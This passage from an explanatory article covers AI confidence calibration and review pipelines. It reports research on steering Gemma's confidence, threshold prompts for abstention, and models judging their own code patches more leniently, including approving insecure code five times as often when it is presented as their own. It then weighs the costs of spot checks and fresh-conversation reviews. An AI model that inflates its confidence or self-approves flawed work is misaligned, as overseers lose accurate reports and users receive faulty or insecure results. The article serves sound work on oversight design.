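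For the causal test, the researchers compared Gemma 3 27B's activations on questions where it had been more and less confident. They then added the difference to its activations, or subtracted it, while it answered new questions. The first three columns of figures below follow from the published rates, and the last applies the example costs of 10 for an error and 2 for reviewing each abstention.

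| Change to Gemma | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence lowered | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 2.7 |
| Confidence raised | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 4.5 |

Raising Gemma's confidence made it answer nearly every question, although it had no new information about them. Wrong answers roughly tripled. A hint that makes a model more confident without making it more accurate would likely have the same effect.

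It is unclear how much of the effect was due to confidence itself. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence examples by comparing the probability of Gemma's best answer with the probability of the abstain option, so the change they made to its activations may have partly encoded a tendency to abstain. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67.1% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but they count a lower probability of abstaining as one of those shifts, and that is nearly the same as the result they are trying to explain.

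Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, as a pipeline might. The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. It seems safer to have the model report its confidence as a number and let the software compare it with the threshold.

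### Models that review their own work

Models are cheap reviewers, and the one that did the work is often already running. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their own work more leniently. Ten models rated code patches and other actions, such as handling emails. The researchers presented the same work in three ways: in the user's message in a fresh conversation, in the model's own previous turn, and in the same reply where the model produced it.

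Models often rated work as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own. In a fresh conversation, their ratings almost perfectly separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same reply. This drop is more useful than the 0.99 figure, which probably won't carry over to harder work, since judges in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* scored far lower on a more difficult set of patches.

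Models' extra leniency toward their own patches was greater when the patches were incorrect. Raising the approval cutoff therefore can't fully correct for it, because that would also reject good work. In one test with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as their own. Suppose work is right 60% of the time, a fresh reviewer misses 10% of errors, and a model reviewing itself misses 50%. If a review adds 2 units of loss and each missed error adds 10, the expected loss is 2.4 with the fresh reviewer and 4 with self-review, the same as accepting everything without review.

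Where the work appeared in the conversation mattered more than what the model was told about who wrote it. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the work, and weaker or absent when the researchers inserted work by another model or a person into the model's turn. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. The general direction of the bias is not in much doubt, because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found the same.

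Developers often test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples written by others, where the bias is smallest. The same model could do much worse when reviewing its own work. A fair test has the model produce new work and review it under the conditions of the real pipeline.

A planner that reviews the final result is partly reviewing its own work, because it supplied some of the steps and another model did the rest. Khullar and colleagues didn't test this kind of shared work. If the planner reviews in the same conversation where it wrote the plan, it will probably be somewhat lenient towards the parts that follow the plan. A fresh conversation should remove most of that leniency, but a new copy of the same model may still share the misunderstanding behind a faulty step.

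### Safeguards and their costs

The software can ask the model for a confidence estimate before showing it any help, and again afterwards. The earlier estimate is the relevant one for assigning unaided work, because a hint can't have influenced it. Comparing the change in confidence with the measured rise in success gives the excess update for that kind of help. The software should get the earlier estimate in a separate conversation, because asking for one can change how a model does the task, as Cheng and colleagues found with tool use.

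The earlier estimate will usually still be too high, though. Calibration training could improve both estimates for familiar kinds of help.

Measured results are more reliable than the model's self-assessment. The software can track separate success rates for each kind of task, with and without help, and use the rate that matches the next assignment. It should also record what the help was, since a complete plan and a search result may improve results by very different amounts.

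However, each rate then rests on fewer results. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% threshold with reasonable confidence takes about 24 checked tasks, which gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Ten kinds of task with three levels of help would need 720 checked tasks, at a total review cost of 1,440 in the example. A pipeline with fewer tasks than that would have to combine similar categories.

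If models always get help, there is no record of how well they perform without it. The software would need to withhold help from some tasks, chosen at random. Without random selection, it might withhold help mainly from easy tasks, and the unaided success rate would look too high.

The easiest way to improve a review is to start a fresh conversation for it. The reviewer should see the original request and the finished work, but not the worker's confidence, which could anchor its own. Withholding the plan may also help, since a reviewer who has the plan may check only that the work follows it, but without it the reviewer may spend time rediscovering why the worker made a choice. Using a different model gives some protection against repeated mistakes, but less than one might expect, because several overconfident models can agree on the same wrong prediction. Human review is worthwhile when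 errors would be serious or irreversible, provided that the person has the time and knowledge to find them.

If the software sends only low-confidence work for review, even good reviewers can't catch errors in the high-confidence work it accepts, which is where an excess update does the most harm. Spot checks, meaning reviews of randomly chosen accepted tasks, show how accurate that work is.

Checking accepted tasks also costs less than it appears to. Suppose the software checks 20 accepted tasks for which the model reported 85% confidence. If the reports are accurate, about three of the tasks will contain errors. If the true success rate is 60%, about eight will, a result that would be unlikely if the reports were accurate. Each check costs 2. At an 85% success rate, it prevents errors worth 1.5 on average, for a net cost of 0.5. At 60%, it prevents errors worth 4, for a net saving of 2.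 The 20 checks therefore have a net cost of 10 if the reports are accurate and save 40 if the true rate is 60%. This assumes that the reviewer can recognise an error at the time of the check, which is harder for work whose faults appear only months later.
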